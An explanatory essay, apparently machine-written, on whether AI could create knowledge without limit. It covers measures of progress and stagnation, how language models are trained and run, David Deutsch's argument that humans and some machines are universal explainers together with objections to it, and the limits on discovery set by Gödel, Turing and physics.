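# Can AI create knowledge without limit, or will progress stagnate?

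## What open-ended knowledge creation and stagnation mean

Open-ended knowledge creation is the continuing production of explanations, concepts and discoveries that are new to an observer and that the observer can still learn from. Humans have done this, with interruptions, for several thousand years. AI now contributes, and nobody knows whether advanced AI could continue indefinitely or whether progress would eventually slow, narrow or stop. Some of the disagreement arises because people often use "unlimited" and "stagnating" to mean quite different things.

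Unlike science, chess poses a fixed problem. Its rules define the board, the legal moves and what counts as a win, and these don't change. A chess engine, a program that chooses moves, can get stronger for decades, but it only gets better at solving that same problem. Its improvement also has a limit, because chess under tournament rules is a finite game. A perfect strategy therefore exists, and an engine that played it could not improve further.

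The questions scientists can ask change as they develop new concepts. Nobody in 1750 could ask how much the entropy of a gas rises when it expands, because the concept of entropy dates from the 1860s. Once physicists had it, they could pose a range of such problems and solve many of them. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) describes the difference as one between searching a space and changing it. One of its examples is the equation x + 5 = 3, which has no solution without negative numbers. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since chess players have also coined concepts, such as the pin and the isolated pawn, and much scientific work consists of solving well-posed problems.

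Velthoven and Marcus (2024), in *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy, and implications for science*, follow the philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch in describing knowledge as the explanations that best solve the problems at hand. In ordinary usage, knowledge also includes skills and reliable forecasts. A prediction states what will happen without necessarily explaining how or why. Babylonian astronomers predicted lunar eclipses from repeating cycles in their records, but did not explain them by the Earth's shadow. The shadow explains why lunar eclipses happen only at full moon. It also explains what a person standing on the Moon would see, which no table of past eclipses covers. Velthoven and Marcus give a modern example from quantum physics, the "shut up and calculate" attitude, which accepts correct predictions and leaves aside what they reveal about the world.

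Discovery means finding something that already existed, such as the planet Neptune, and invention means making something new, such as the telescope. New concepts are hard to classify as either, and philosophers still dispute whether mathematicians discovered or invented negative numbers.

Popper held that a result can be knowledge even if nobody understands it, because knowledge in his objective sense can exist in a book or a library without a knower. AI has given this view more practical importance. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions a single batch of hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, many of them written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. On Popper's account, a correct proof in that batch adds to knowledge even if nobody ever reads it, so counting only what people understand would give a smaller total.

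Popper (1902–1994) also argued that knowledge grows by conjecture and criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* sets out his scheme as P1 → TT → EE → P2: an initial problem (P1), a tentative theory meant to solve it (TT), the elimination of errors (EE), and the further problems that arise on the way (P2). The theory is a guess that goes beyond existing knowledge. Tests can refute it but cannot prove it, just as a single working perpetual motion machine would refute the conservation of energy but no number of failed ones proves it. Einstein's theory of relativity implied that starlight bends near the Sun. Arthur Eddington's observations of 1919 could have refuted the theory but did not, which for Popper corroborated it without proving it. In practice refutation is less clear-cut, since the measurement may be wrong, and scientists keep a theory that has failed a test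 until they have a better one. Deutsch builds on this scheme in arguing that people are universal explainers, able to create and understand any explanation that can be understood.

### Three meanings of unlimited progress

Each cycle of Popper's scheme ends in a new problem, so the scheme has no built-in last step, but it doesn't specify how much knowledge each cycle adds. If we suppose for now that knowledge comes in units, "unlimited progress" can mean that progress never stops (every period adds something), that it never slows (every period adds at least as much as the one before), or that total knowledge has no upper bound (it eventually exceeds any given number).

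Progress that keeps slowing but never stops may or may not have an upper limit. Suppose the first period adds 1 unit of knowledge, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. Progress slows in every period, but the total eventually passes any limit. This is because 1/3 + 1/4 is more than 1/2, the next four terms together also exceed 1/2, and so do the next eight. The total can always grow by another half unit, although each group of terms spans twice as many periods as the last. If the additions instead halve each period (1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, and so on), progress also never stops, but the total never reaches 2, because each addition covers only half of the remaining distance.

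| Periods elapsed | 1 + 1 + 1 + ... | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... | 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.83 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.998 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | just under 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 14.39 | just under 2 |

After three periods the two slowing series are almost level, so we could not tell from a short record which of them has a ceiling. Having no ceiling also guarantees little in practice. If a period lasts a year, the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... takes 12,367 years to pass 10. In the 5,000th year the gain would be only 1/5,000 of a unit, which people living then could reasonably call stagnation.

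Steady or rising additions imply the other two claims, because the total after n periods is at least n times the first addition. An unbounded total implies much less, since it allows for pauses. A civilization could learn nothing for a thousand years at a stretch and still pass every limit, provided it always starts learning again and its additions do not shrink too fast.

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed in 1978 that scientific knowledge grows slowly but without a ceiling, in proportion to the logarithm of the total research effort. If raising the total effort from 10 to 100 produces one step of progress, the next step of the same size requires raising it to 1,000. *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* tests this law on publication data for nineteenth-century mathematics and physics, which fit it except in the early phases of each discipline.

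"Slows" can mean that less is added each year or that the percentage growth falls. A library with 1,000 books that buys 50 a year grows by 5%. Twenty years later it holds 2,000, and buying 50 a year increases it by only 2.5%. Exponential growth keeps the percentage constant. In hyperbolic growth, which Genewein and colleagues discuss as a possible result of AI improving AI, the percentage rises with the quantity. If something doubles in one year, then in six months, then in three months, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit inside two years, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... never exceeds 2. No real quantity becomes infinite, and Genewein and colleagues expect frictions in finite systems to lower growth rates long before that point, bending the curve into an S.

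### Four things that can stagnate

Nobody has a good unit of knowledge, so claims about stagnation rely on narrower measures, such as benchmark scores or national income. One of these can rise while another falls.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, includes four scenarios for the abilities of AI systems in 2030. The scenarios come from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization. In them, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and each has a historical parallel. The speed of passenger aircraft rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Antibiotic discovery slowed after the 1960s, once researchers had made the easier discoveries that existing methods allowed. The power of computer chips doubled about every two years for five decades. DNA sequencing improved faster than exponentially between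 2000 and 2020 because of new methods.

A stall in AI progress is hard to measure. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Later models can gain at most two points, so scores on this benchmark will flatten even if mathematical ability keeps improving. Inputs are easier to measure. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. This combines growth of 1.5 times from hardware, 2.5 times from spending and 3 times from algorithms, multiplied together. How much this growth improves ability is uncertain. If every equal step in ability requires ten times the compute, tenfold annual growth in compute produces one step a year.

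Scientific knowledge can also stagnate through success, when few important things are left to find. The science writer John Horgan gave a version of this view in Edge's *Why I Think Science Is Ending*. He thinks scientists' map of reality is essentially true and will still hold in 1,000 years, which leaves future research with "only incremental returns".

Research productivity, the progress made per unit of effort, can fall without progress slowing. Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018), a blog post on the work of the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, reports that the number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues compared such measures of progress with the number of researchers in each field. Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?* reports that productivity fell as the number of researchers grew. If ten times as many researchers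 produce the same 35% growth, each contributes a tenth as much, but chips improve as fast as before.

Much of the public argument has concerned economic output. Cowen (2019) recalls two books that shaped it: his own *The Great Stagnation* (2011) and *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, in which Robert Gordon argued that no later innovations would match those of industrialization. Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen made a narrower complaint in the *Atlantic*, about science alone. Scientific progress and economic growth don't always go together. A theorem may add nothing to national income, and an economy can grow for years by spreading existing techniques. In AI, for example, Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed task falls at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Those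 savings could raise output considerably even if AI systems gained no new abilities.

A whole civilization stagnates when it survives for a very long time with its technology and ideas stuck far below what nature allows. This is much more severe than a century of weak productivity growth. It also differs from lock-in, in which a society's values or institutions become fixed for a very long time, because a locked-in society might still improve its technology.

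### How developers build current AI systems

Developers build a language model in stages. The model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each error to make the correct token more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The public internet holds roughly ten trillion tokens of high-quality text, and the largest training sets already approach that figure. People wrote most of this text, but some training data is synthetic, meaning that other models generated it. Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Opus 5 lists synthetic data along with public internet data and other datasets.

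Reinforcement learning comes next. In one form, people compare answers and training pushes the model toward those they prefer. Another form replaces human judgment with a verifier, which is anything that accepts or rejects a candidate result. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the simplest version. The model receives a question, writes out its reasoning and puts its final answer in a marked place. A program compares that answer with a stored one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Training aims to maximize the average reward.

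Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two succeed. The algorithm changes the weights to make the steps in those two more probable. If all eight fail, this simple scheme has no success to reinforce. The reward depends only on the final answer, so a lucky guess, a sound derivation and a correct method that appears in no textbook all receive the same reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists other signals that a machine can check, including software tests, proof validity and simulator scores.

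A trained model can also spend more computation on a problem while it is in use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes models that produce a long chain of thought before they answer, and that learn through training to try different strategies and recognize mistakes. Developers can also collect many separate attempts, then take the most common answer or let a verifier choose. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, a hundred attempts have a 99.4% chance of including at least one success, but this helps only if something can pick out the right one. The weights ordinarily stay fixed during this search, so a result survives only if the system stores it or developers include it in later training.

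Software around the model can give it tools such as a web browser, a memory and a place to run code. This makes it an agent, a system that pursues a goal through many steps, and several agents can share a task. Anthropic tested two arrangements with Claude Opus 5. In one, five or ten equal agents all saw the full task and exchanged messages, with one of them coordinating. In the other, a lead agent created helpers that saw only the instructions it gave them. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the team of ten scored 93.6%, 3.1 percentage points above the best single agent. On a test of rebuilding computer programs, a team of five reached a mid-range score 2.2 times as fast as one agent. Most of the benefit was speed, and the teams processed more tokens in total.

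## The argument that people, and some machines, can explain anything

David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, holds that anything that can create explanations at all is a universal explainer. That includes humans, and it would include a computer running the right program. If he is right, the design of the human mind doesn't limit what people can come to understand, and the same goes for a thinking machine.

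He built up the argument in two books, *The Fabric of Reality* (1997) and *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), and in essays on AI from 2012 and 2019. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A universal computer, given enough time and memory, can simulate any finite physical process.
2. Brains are physical objects, so thinking is a physical process.
3. A computer could therefore run a program that thinks as people do. Deutsch calls any being that thinks in this way a person, whatever its material.
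4. Explaining, like computing, becomes universal once a system passes a certain threshold, and humans have passed it.
5. So no mind can think anything that humans in principle cannot, given enough time and memory.

Most of the dispute is about the last two steps.

### Why a computer could think

In the 1930s the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape by fixed rules. One version, the universal machine, can do the work of any other if its tape carries a description of that machine. Turing conjectured that it could compute anything people would naturally regard as computable. In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, Deutsch (1985) turned this into a claim about nature: a universal machine working by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. A machine works by finite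 means if each step changes only a finite part of it, the change depends only on a finite part, and the rule can be written down in full. Turing's machine cannot perfectly simulate the systems of classical physics, because they have a continuum of possible states and its tape allows only a countable number of inputs. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer, and argued that nothing then known about nature prevented it from simulating every real finite system.

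Deutsch (2018), in *The Mathematicians' Misconception*, calls this a proof of Turing's conjecture from quantum theory, and adds that quantum theory will not be the final theory of physics. The proof is therefore only as reliable as the physics it assumes. The 1985 paper gives the principle the same standing as the conservation of energy, which no single experiment could refute but which would be rejected if it contradicted a well-tested theory. Physicists have not yet combined quantum mechanics with general relativity, so nobody knows whether a computer could simulate an evaporating black hole, but brains don't seem to depend on physics of that kind.

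Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015) raises a different doubt: the proof used a broader notion of computation than Turing's, so it is odd that Deutsch credits Charles Babbage, a nineteenth-century designer of mechanical computers, with discovering the idea. This difference does less to exclude ordinary computers from the proof than it might seem, because a quantum computer computes the same functions of whole numbers as Turing's machine and differs only in speed. A patient person could simulate one with pencil and paper. But a full description of 300 interacting two-state particles can take 2^300 numbers, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so "enough time and memory" includes amounts that nobody will ever have. This would matter for AI if brains relied on quantum computation. In an essay for the magazine *Aeon*, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) carries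 in abridged form, Deutsch reports that he and most researchers in the quantum theory of computation find that implausible.

The philosopher John Searle objected that "the mind is a program" is only a metaphor, like older comparisons of the mind to steam engines and telegraphs. He also remarked that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. Deutsch answers the first point by arguing that the universality of computation is not a metaphor, because it follows from known physics. The second point has little force when applied to knowledge, because a proof found by a simulated mathematician is a real proof that others can use. Whether the simulation has any experiences is a separate question.

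### The jump to universality

Babbage's first calculating machine, the Difference Engine, could compute only polynomials in one variable, such as x² + x + 41. According to Deutsch, Babbage then realized that adding a few conceptually simple features would let a machine compute every computable function. He never built this machine, the Analytical Engine, but its design had passed the point after which extra hardware, apart from memory, adds nothing to the set of functions a computer can compute. Deutsch noted in 1985 that computer designers soon reach this point. A supercomputer and a cheap phone differ only in speed and storage.

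*The Beginning of Infinity* calls this the jump to universality and gives other examples. A script with one sign per word needs a new sign for every new word, whereas an alphabet can spell words that nobody has coined yet. Roman numerals need new symbols as the numbers grow, while ten digits and a rule about position are enough to write any whole number. Deutsch thinks explaining is like this too. In a conversation with the investor Naval (*David Deutsch*, 2023), he said of artificial general intelligence, by which he means an artificial person, "Once it can do the basic thing, it can do everything."

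In the same conversation, Deutsch argued that explaining has such a threshold by comparing human thought with biological evolution. The bombardier beetle squirts boiling water at its enemies. Evolution could produce this gradually, because squirting cold water is already of some use and warmer water is better. Many species would have benefited from making campfires, but only humans and their close relatives ever have, because half a campfire is useless. People can invent the campfire because they can work through ideas that would be useless on their own. This is a good argument that explanation reaches further than evolution does, but it doesn't follow that explanation's reach is unlimited.

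Deutsch told Naval that to suppose there is a more powerful way of creating knowledge than ours is to invoke the supernatural. That doesn't seem to follow. Humans are better than chimpanzees at forming concepts without breaking any law of physics, and another mind made of ordinary atoms could likewise be better at it than we are.

History gives him firmer support. Deutsch (2009), in *A new way to explain explanation*, points out that the first clue to the origin of starlight came in 1899, with radioactivity, and that physicists had the whole explanation within 40 years. Their brains had essentially the same design as those of people who had wondered about the stars for a hundred thousand years. He blames the delay on cultures that suppressed new ideas. Natural selection cannot have adapted human brains specifically to understand isotopes and antimatter, so the ability it produced must be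 very general. But this evidence includes only successes. If there are things that people cannot even frame a question about, the historical record would not show them.

### Explanations that are hard to vary

Deutsch thinks only some explanations are worth having. In the 2009 talk he compares two accounts of the seasons. In the Greek myth, Hades, god of the underworld, kidnaps Persephone and releases her under a marriage contract that magically compels her to return to him every year. While she is away, her mother Demeter, goddess of the Earth, is sad and makes the world cold. In the modern account, the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans towards the Sun for half the year and away for the other half.

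The myth is testable. If Demeter's sadness causes winter, winter must come everywhere at once, and a Greek who visited Australia would have found that it doesn't. But the Greeks could easily have repaired the story by saying that Demeter pushes heat from her own neighbourhood into the other hemisphere. They could also have replaced it with a story like Deutsch's, in which Persephone escapes and comes back every spring for revenge, cooling Hades' realm and venting its heat to the surface. That version fits the same observations but asserts nearly the opposite. The myth is easy to vary because nothing about the seasons favours a marriage contract over revenge.

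Deutsch calls the tilt theory hard to vary because each of its details plays a part in explaining the seasons. A surface tilted away from a heat source receives less heat, and the axis of a spinning sphere in space keeps pointing the same way. Both facts are known independently of the seasons. Together they also explain the Sun's height in the sky at different times of year, and they imply that the hemispheres have opposite seasons. If Australia and Europe had winter at the same time, defenders of the theory could not have adjusted it to fit.

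Deutsch uses the criterion to reject ideas before anyone tests them. *The Fabric of Reality* gives the example of a theory that eating a kilogram of grass cures the common cold. The theory makes a clear prediction, but nobody tests it, because it doesn't explain how the cure would work and there are infinitely many theories like it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, have tried to make the idea exact, in order to judge explanations of how neural networks work. They score an explanation E as

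log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is the probability that E gives to the data already in hand, and k(E) measures its complexity, for example as the length of the shortest program that generates it. E is hard to vary if it sits at a local maximum, so that no small edit (inserting, deleting, replacing or swapping a few symbols) raises the score.

Suppose an explanation is 200 bits long and gives the data a probability of 2^−40. With logarithms to base 2, it scores −40 − 200 = −240. Adding a 15-bit exception makes the data 2^10 times as probable, but the score falls to −30 − 215 = −245, so the original explanation is still preferred.

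The score handles needless additions well, but it handles free substitutions much less well, and these are Deutsch's main complaint about the myth. Replacing Demeter with another goddess whose name is the same length changes neither accuracy nor complexity, so the score stays the same. If no other edit raises the score, the myth counts as a local maximum despite being tied with its variants. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do class the myth as easy to vary, because anyone could change the characters and keep the predictions, but they base this on reading the story, not on the formula. A stricter rule that every edit must lower the score would exclude the myth, but also nearly everything else, since any theory can be reworded into one that is just as good.

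Elton (2020), in *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, had already seen the difficulty with simplicity. Deutsch's own example, "Demeter did it", is about as simple as an explanation can be, yet it is very easy to vary. Elton adds that the idea of varying an explanation makes sense only if we restrict which variations count, because enough edits can turn any explanation into any other. It is not obvious how to choose that restriction without already knowing which details matter.

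Ayonrinde and Jaburi also adapt a measure of how ad hoc a patch is. It takes the probability of the added hypothesis by itself and subtracts its probability given the original explanation and background knowledge. In the Greek patch, Demeter pushes heat into the other hemisphere. This is far more likely if Demeter exists, so the difference is negative and the patch doesn't count as ad hoc.

The score also doesn't measure whether an explanation identifies causes. A short formula for every planet's position would score very well but explain no more than the Babylonian eclipse records did. Deutsch imagines an oracle that predicts the outcome of any experiment without explaining it. It could warn engineers that their spaceship will explode on take-off, but they would still have to work out why, and what to change. Ayonrinde and Jaburi separately require an explanation to trace a causal chain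 from step to step. That is sensible, but it means that the score covers only part of what Deutsch had in mind.

### Running a program without understanding it

Deutsch (2019) argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that all thinking is computation and that any universal computer can emulate any other. He concludes that human brains can think anything that an artificial person can, subject only to limits of speed and memory.

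This version proves too much, because it would also apply to apes and phones. In the podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Patel pressed Deutsch on differences in ability, and Deutsch said that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind too, if somebody made intricate enough changes to its neurons. A phone is also a universal computer. Yet apes don't understand quantum mechanics, and a phone fresh from the factory explains nothing. They lack the program, and universal hardware doesn't supply it.

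Suppose we had the complete program of an alien mind that understands a concept foreign to us, and a clerk executed it by hand. The clerk would carry out every step of the alien's reasoning and learn nothing about the concept. Searle made a similar case in 1980 with the Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows rules for manipulating characters and produces sensible replies. He concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. Deutsch need not go that far, because he holds, in the essay that the Oxford Martin School carries, that the person is the running program and not the computer. On that view, the alien program understands the concept and the clerk is merely its hardware. But then the clerk's brain can "think" the concept only in the sense that it can run another mind that does. This is a much weaker claim than that humans can understand whatever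 aliens or AIs can.

The argument therefore depends on step 4, the claim that the human program itself can reach the concept by conjecture and criticism, starting from what people already know. Claims of this kind have been proved in computing, where a machine's repertoire is a well-defined set of functions and Turing showed how one machine can compute the functions of all the others. Nobody has defined the set of all explanations, or shown how one explainer could reach those of any other. Deutsch may have ruled out such a proof himself, since he also holds that an artificial person has no specifiable functionality, meaning no fixed criterion for a successful output. It is hard to see how anyone could prove that something is universal without specifying what it does.

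Step 4 is therefore a conjecture, which is no objection to it for a follower of Popper. Two facts give it some support. People often change their own mental programs. For example, a student who can't understand quantum mechanics learns linear algebra and then can. People also write things down, so they can take in an idea piece by piece when it is too large to hold in mind at once.

Patel tried to test the claim on people as they are. By his figures, over a fifth of American adults fall in the lowest band of a national literacy survey, where people struggle to total a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could create the theory of quantum computing, and Deutsch said yes, unless they have brain damage. If the share is that large, Deutsch thinks the cause must be "software", meaning culture and what a person has wanted to learn. Patel then cited studies in which the IQs of identical twins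 raised apart correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch replied that correlations are everywhere, and that the real cause might be something unmeasured, such as how adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half in response to some trait the twins share. He meant this only as an illustration, but an unknown factor of this sort could explain away any correlation, which is the same fault he finds in the Demeter myth. The twin studies make it less plausible that hardware matters only at the extremes, but they don't refute universality, because a difference in test scores is not a limit on what a person could eventually understand.

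### Problems and mysteries

The linguist Noam Chomsky, in *Reflections on Language* (1975), separated problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which may be permanently beyond them. He likes the example of a rat, which can learn many mazes but never one where the correct turns follow the prime numbers. He argues that a child can learn a language from little evidence because inborn structure narrows the options, and that the same structure makes other conceivable languages unlearnable. If the mind's other abilities also come from inborn structure, they should have limits too.

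Colin McGinn gave the idea its usual name, cognitive closure, in a 1989 paper on consciousness. A mind is closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to understand that property. The property need not be magical, and a different sort of mind might understand it easily. McGinn thought that humans are closed to whatever property of the brain produces experience.

Deutsch told Patel that he cannot refute claims of this type by experiment, but he thinks each of them is a bad explanation because the same argument could be made for anything. One could equally claim that a humanoid robot replaced Patel a minute ago and will behave exactly like him for the next few minutes. A claim that something is impossible has to come with an explanation of why. Mathematicians have such an explanation for undecidable propositions, because they can show that no proof will settle them. Deutsch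 argues that even undecidability would not prevent understanding. If a law of physics contained an undecidable function f(x), physicists could not evaluate it and would lose some predictions, but they could still write it down and study its properties.

This is a fair reply to Chomsky's general worry, which gives us no way to tell which questions are mysteries, so anyone can put a favourite unsolved problem on the list. McGinn is harder to dismiss because he gives a reason. He argues that introspection acquaints us with experiences but never with the brain, while perception shows us the brain but never an experience. Since we form concepts of unseen things by extending what we perceive, he says, no amount of looking at brains will lead to a concept that connects the two. Deutsch has to reject this account of how we form concepts, and in the 2009 talk he argues that the unseen things in scientific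 theories don't resemble what we see at all. The decisive evidence for curved space-time, for example, was a photograph of an eclipse with a dot in a slightly different place. Physics supports him here, since nobody got the idea of curved space-time by examining such dots more closely. The philosopher Daniel Dennett also objected to McGinn that monkeys don't puzzle over electrons, whereas people at least understand the question they are supposed to be unable to answer.

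Still, the burden of proof is less one-sided than Deutsch makes it. If a particular claim of closure is a bad explanation, that is a reason not to believe the claim, but it is not a reason to believe that no closed questions exist, as step 5 requires.

### Speed, memory and quality

Even if humans can understand anything in principle, many ideas may be out of reach in practice because they would take far longer than a lifetime to work out. Deutsch accepts that such limits exist. He gave Patel the example of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. For 25 cities there are about 3 × 10^23 possible trips, and a computer checking a billion of them every second would need about 10 million years.

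He replies that people can match a computer's speed and memory by using the same technology to improve their own thinking, and he notes that they have used tools to think since the invention of writing. Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain so easily, and he seems right for now. Writing extends memory and a calculator speeds up arithmetic, but neither lets a person grasp a new idea a million times as fast. That would probably require running the person's mind on different hardware, which nobody knows how to do.

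The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), distinguishes speed superintelligence, a system that does everything a human mind can do but much faster, from quality superintelligence, which is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. He calculates that a human mind running a million times as fast could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. By quality he means a difference like the one between humans and chimpanzees, which extra time would not make up. The writer Vernor Vinge asked in 1993 whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would reach any human insight.

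In the travelling salesman problem, improving the quality of the method has helped far more than increasing speed would. A computer 1,000 times as fast as another could check every trip through 27 cities in the time the other needs for 25. With better mathematics, researchers in 2006 found a route through 85,900 points and proved it was the shortest. Deutsch could cite this example in his favour, though, because the improvement came from ideas that people had and that others can learn. In his view, differences in quality between persons are differences in ideas.

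Bostrom attributes part of the difference to wiring. Some people of normal intelligence cannot recognize a tune, which suggests that certain talents depend on specialized circuits as well as on general ability. Deutsch told Patel that a person born without such a circuit could have it added, using the capacity for love as his example. He argued that the circuit can only be a computer that sends signals to the rest of the brain and adjusts its chemistry, so an artificial device that computed the same signals would do the same job. That may well be true, but it changes the claim, because "what humans can think" now includes what they could think after engineers had added new parts to their brains. By that standard, a rat could run Chomsky's maze, since engineers could add parts to its brain too.

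Deutsch and Bostrom would both say that a dog's mind run faster is still a dog's mind. Bostrom also holds that any form of superintelligence could eventually build the others, and that humans have the same indirect reach if they can build one of them. But they disagree about whether there is a second threshold above the human one, as large as the one between humans and apes. Deutsch denies it by analogy with computers, which have no second threshold. Nobody has found a more capable mind that understands things people could not learn, but for most of history there was no candidate to examine.

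### What the argument would settle about AI

Steps 1 to 3, if sound, show that an artificial person is possible, but not how to build one or how hard that would be. In 2012 Deutsch thought that a single idea might be missing. Humans can explain and apes cannot, so the information that makes the difference must lie in the small part of human DNA that differs from a chimpanzee's. Elton puts the human genome at about 750 megabytes. If about 1.2% of its letters differ from the chimpanzee's, those differences come to roughly 9 megabytes, the size of a small program. But they modify an ape's brain, which already sees, moves, remembers and learns, and an engineer starting from nothing would have to supply those abilities too.

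Step 4 makes the conclusion much stronger. An artificial person would never run out of explanations it could grasp, and humans could in principle understand anything it discovered, though perhaps centuries later. Progress could then end only for reasons other than the design of minds, such as finite physical resources or bad decisions. Deutsch told Patel that unlimited horizons do not guarantee "that we will get anywhere", and that decline could begin tomorrow.

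The argument doesn't settle whether any existing system has crossed the threshold, and it makes this hard to judge. If explaining is all or nothing, a system's rising test scores need not mean that it is getting closer. In a February 2023 interview with Naval, Deutsch said that AI was, if anything, moving away from the goal, but AI systems have changed a lot since then. He has never offered a test. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* he objects that the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a program from a person by conversation, needs a judge who can already think, and that a test with a predetermined objective measures the wrong thing. He expects people to recognize an artificial person when they see one.

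The closest Deutsch came to naming a sign, in his conversation with Naval, was a chess program that says it would prefer checkers when nobody has told it about checkers. Language models are trained on text about checkers and about programs that rebel, so a similar remark from one of them would be weak evidence. A hard-to-vary explanation of something previously unexplained, absent from everything the system had learned from, would be much stronger evidence. It would show that the system can explain something, but concluding that it can explain everything would also require Deutsch's step 4.

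## Whether there is an end to what can be discovered

A mind that could grasp any explanation might still run out of things to discover, even though there are infinitely many truths. The list 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 1 = 3 and so on is endless, but one rule covers all of it, and nobody would call working through it discovery. It is harder to say whether a fixed set of rules could cover every truth and, if not, whether the truths it missed would be worth finding.

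### Mathematics cannot be finished

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no fixed set of axioms settles every question of arithmetic. His proof applies to any list of axioms that a machine could write out, that never leads to a contradiction, and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. For any such list, he showed how to construct a statement about whole numbers that amounts to "this statement has no proof from these axioms". If the axioms proved this statement, they would also prove that a proof of it exists, which contradicts it. So the axioms don't prove the statement, which means it is true. Mathematicians can add it as a new axiom, but there is then another true statement that the longer list can't prove.

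Turing proved a related result in 1936, that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. Suppose an algorithm H could. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to predict whether that program stops when it runs on its own text, and then does the opposite. If D runs on its own text, it stops exactly when H predicts that it won't, so H is wrong about D.

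Many questions in arithmetic are equivalent to asking whether a particular program ever stops. For example, Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program that checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stops at the first exception, will stop only if the conjecture is false. A program H that could determine whether any given program stops would settle the conjecture, and every other question of this form, without anyone needing a new idea. Since H cannot exist, no fixed program can answer every question in mathematics.

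Relativity seems to offer a way around this. An observer could wait near a black hole, where time passes slowly, while a computer far away keeps running. If the computer could complete infinitely many steps during a finite wait, the observer would learn whether any given program stops. Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, argue that physics rules out such schemes. By their calculation, which relies partly on conjectures about quantum gravity, the speed-up can grow at most exponentially with time, at a rate set by the energies that the observer and the computer can withstand. The speed-up would therefore never become infinite in a finite time.

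Gödel's and Turing's results therefore imply that any fixed method will miss infinitely many truths, but not that these truths are interesting. Gödel constructed his statement to be unprovable, and mathematicians would otherwise have had no reason to study it. Some undecided statements arise naturally. The continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinity lies between that of the whole numbers and that of the points on a line, can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms of set theory. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have whole-number solutions, so some of these equations will always require new ideas, though beyond a certain point the ones that remain may just be long and uninteresting.

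If people care only about statements that fit into 1,000 symbols, chosen from an alphabet of 100, the number of statements is finite. There are at most 10^2000 of them, but no physically possible computer could examine them all.

### Limits on storage and computation

A region of limited size and energy can hold only so much information. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein put the maximum at

2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits

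where R is the radius of the region, E is its total energy including the energy of its mass, ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. For a one-kilogram computer with a radius of 10 centimetres, this comes to about 2.6 × 10^42 bits. Speed has a limit too. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023) describes the Margolus–Levitin theorem, which caps the rate of computation per unit of energy. The same computer could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations a second, and only if it used all of its mass as energy.

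Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, or about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. As *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026) recounts, Charles Bennett then showed that the logical steps themselves require no minimum energy. A computer with unlimited blank memory could in principle run on almost no energy, but a finite memory eventually fills up, and the computer must then use energy to erase something.

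Erasing information takes less energy at lower temperatures, so *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) proposes that advanced civilizations might lie dormant until the universe cools. Bennett, the economist Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that a civilization gains nothing by waiting, because it can already transfer its waste entropy to other matter that is not yet fully disordered.

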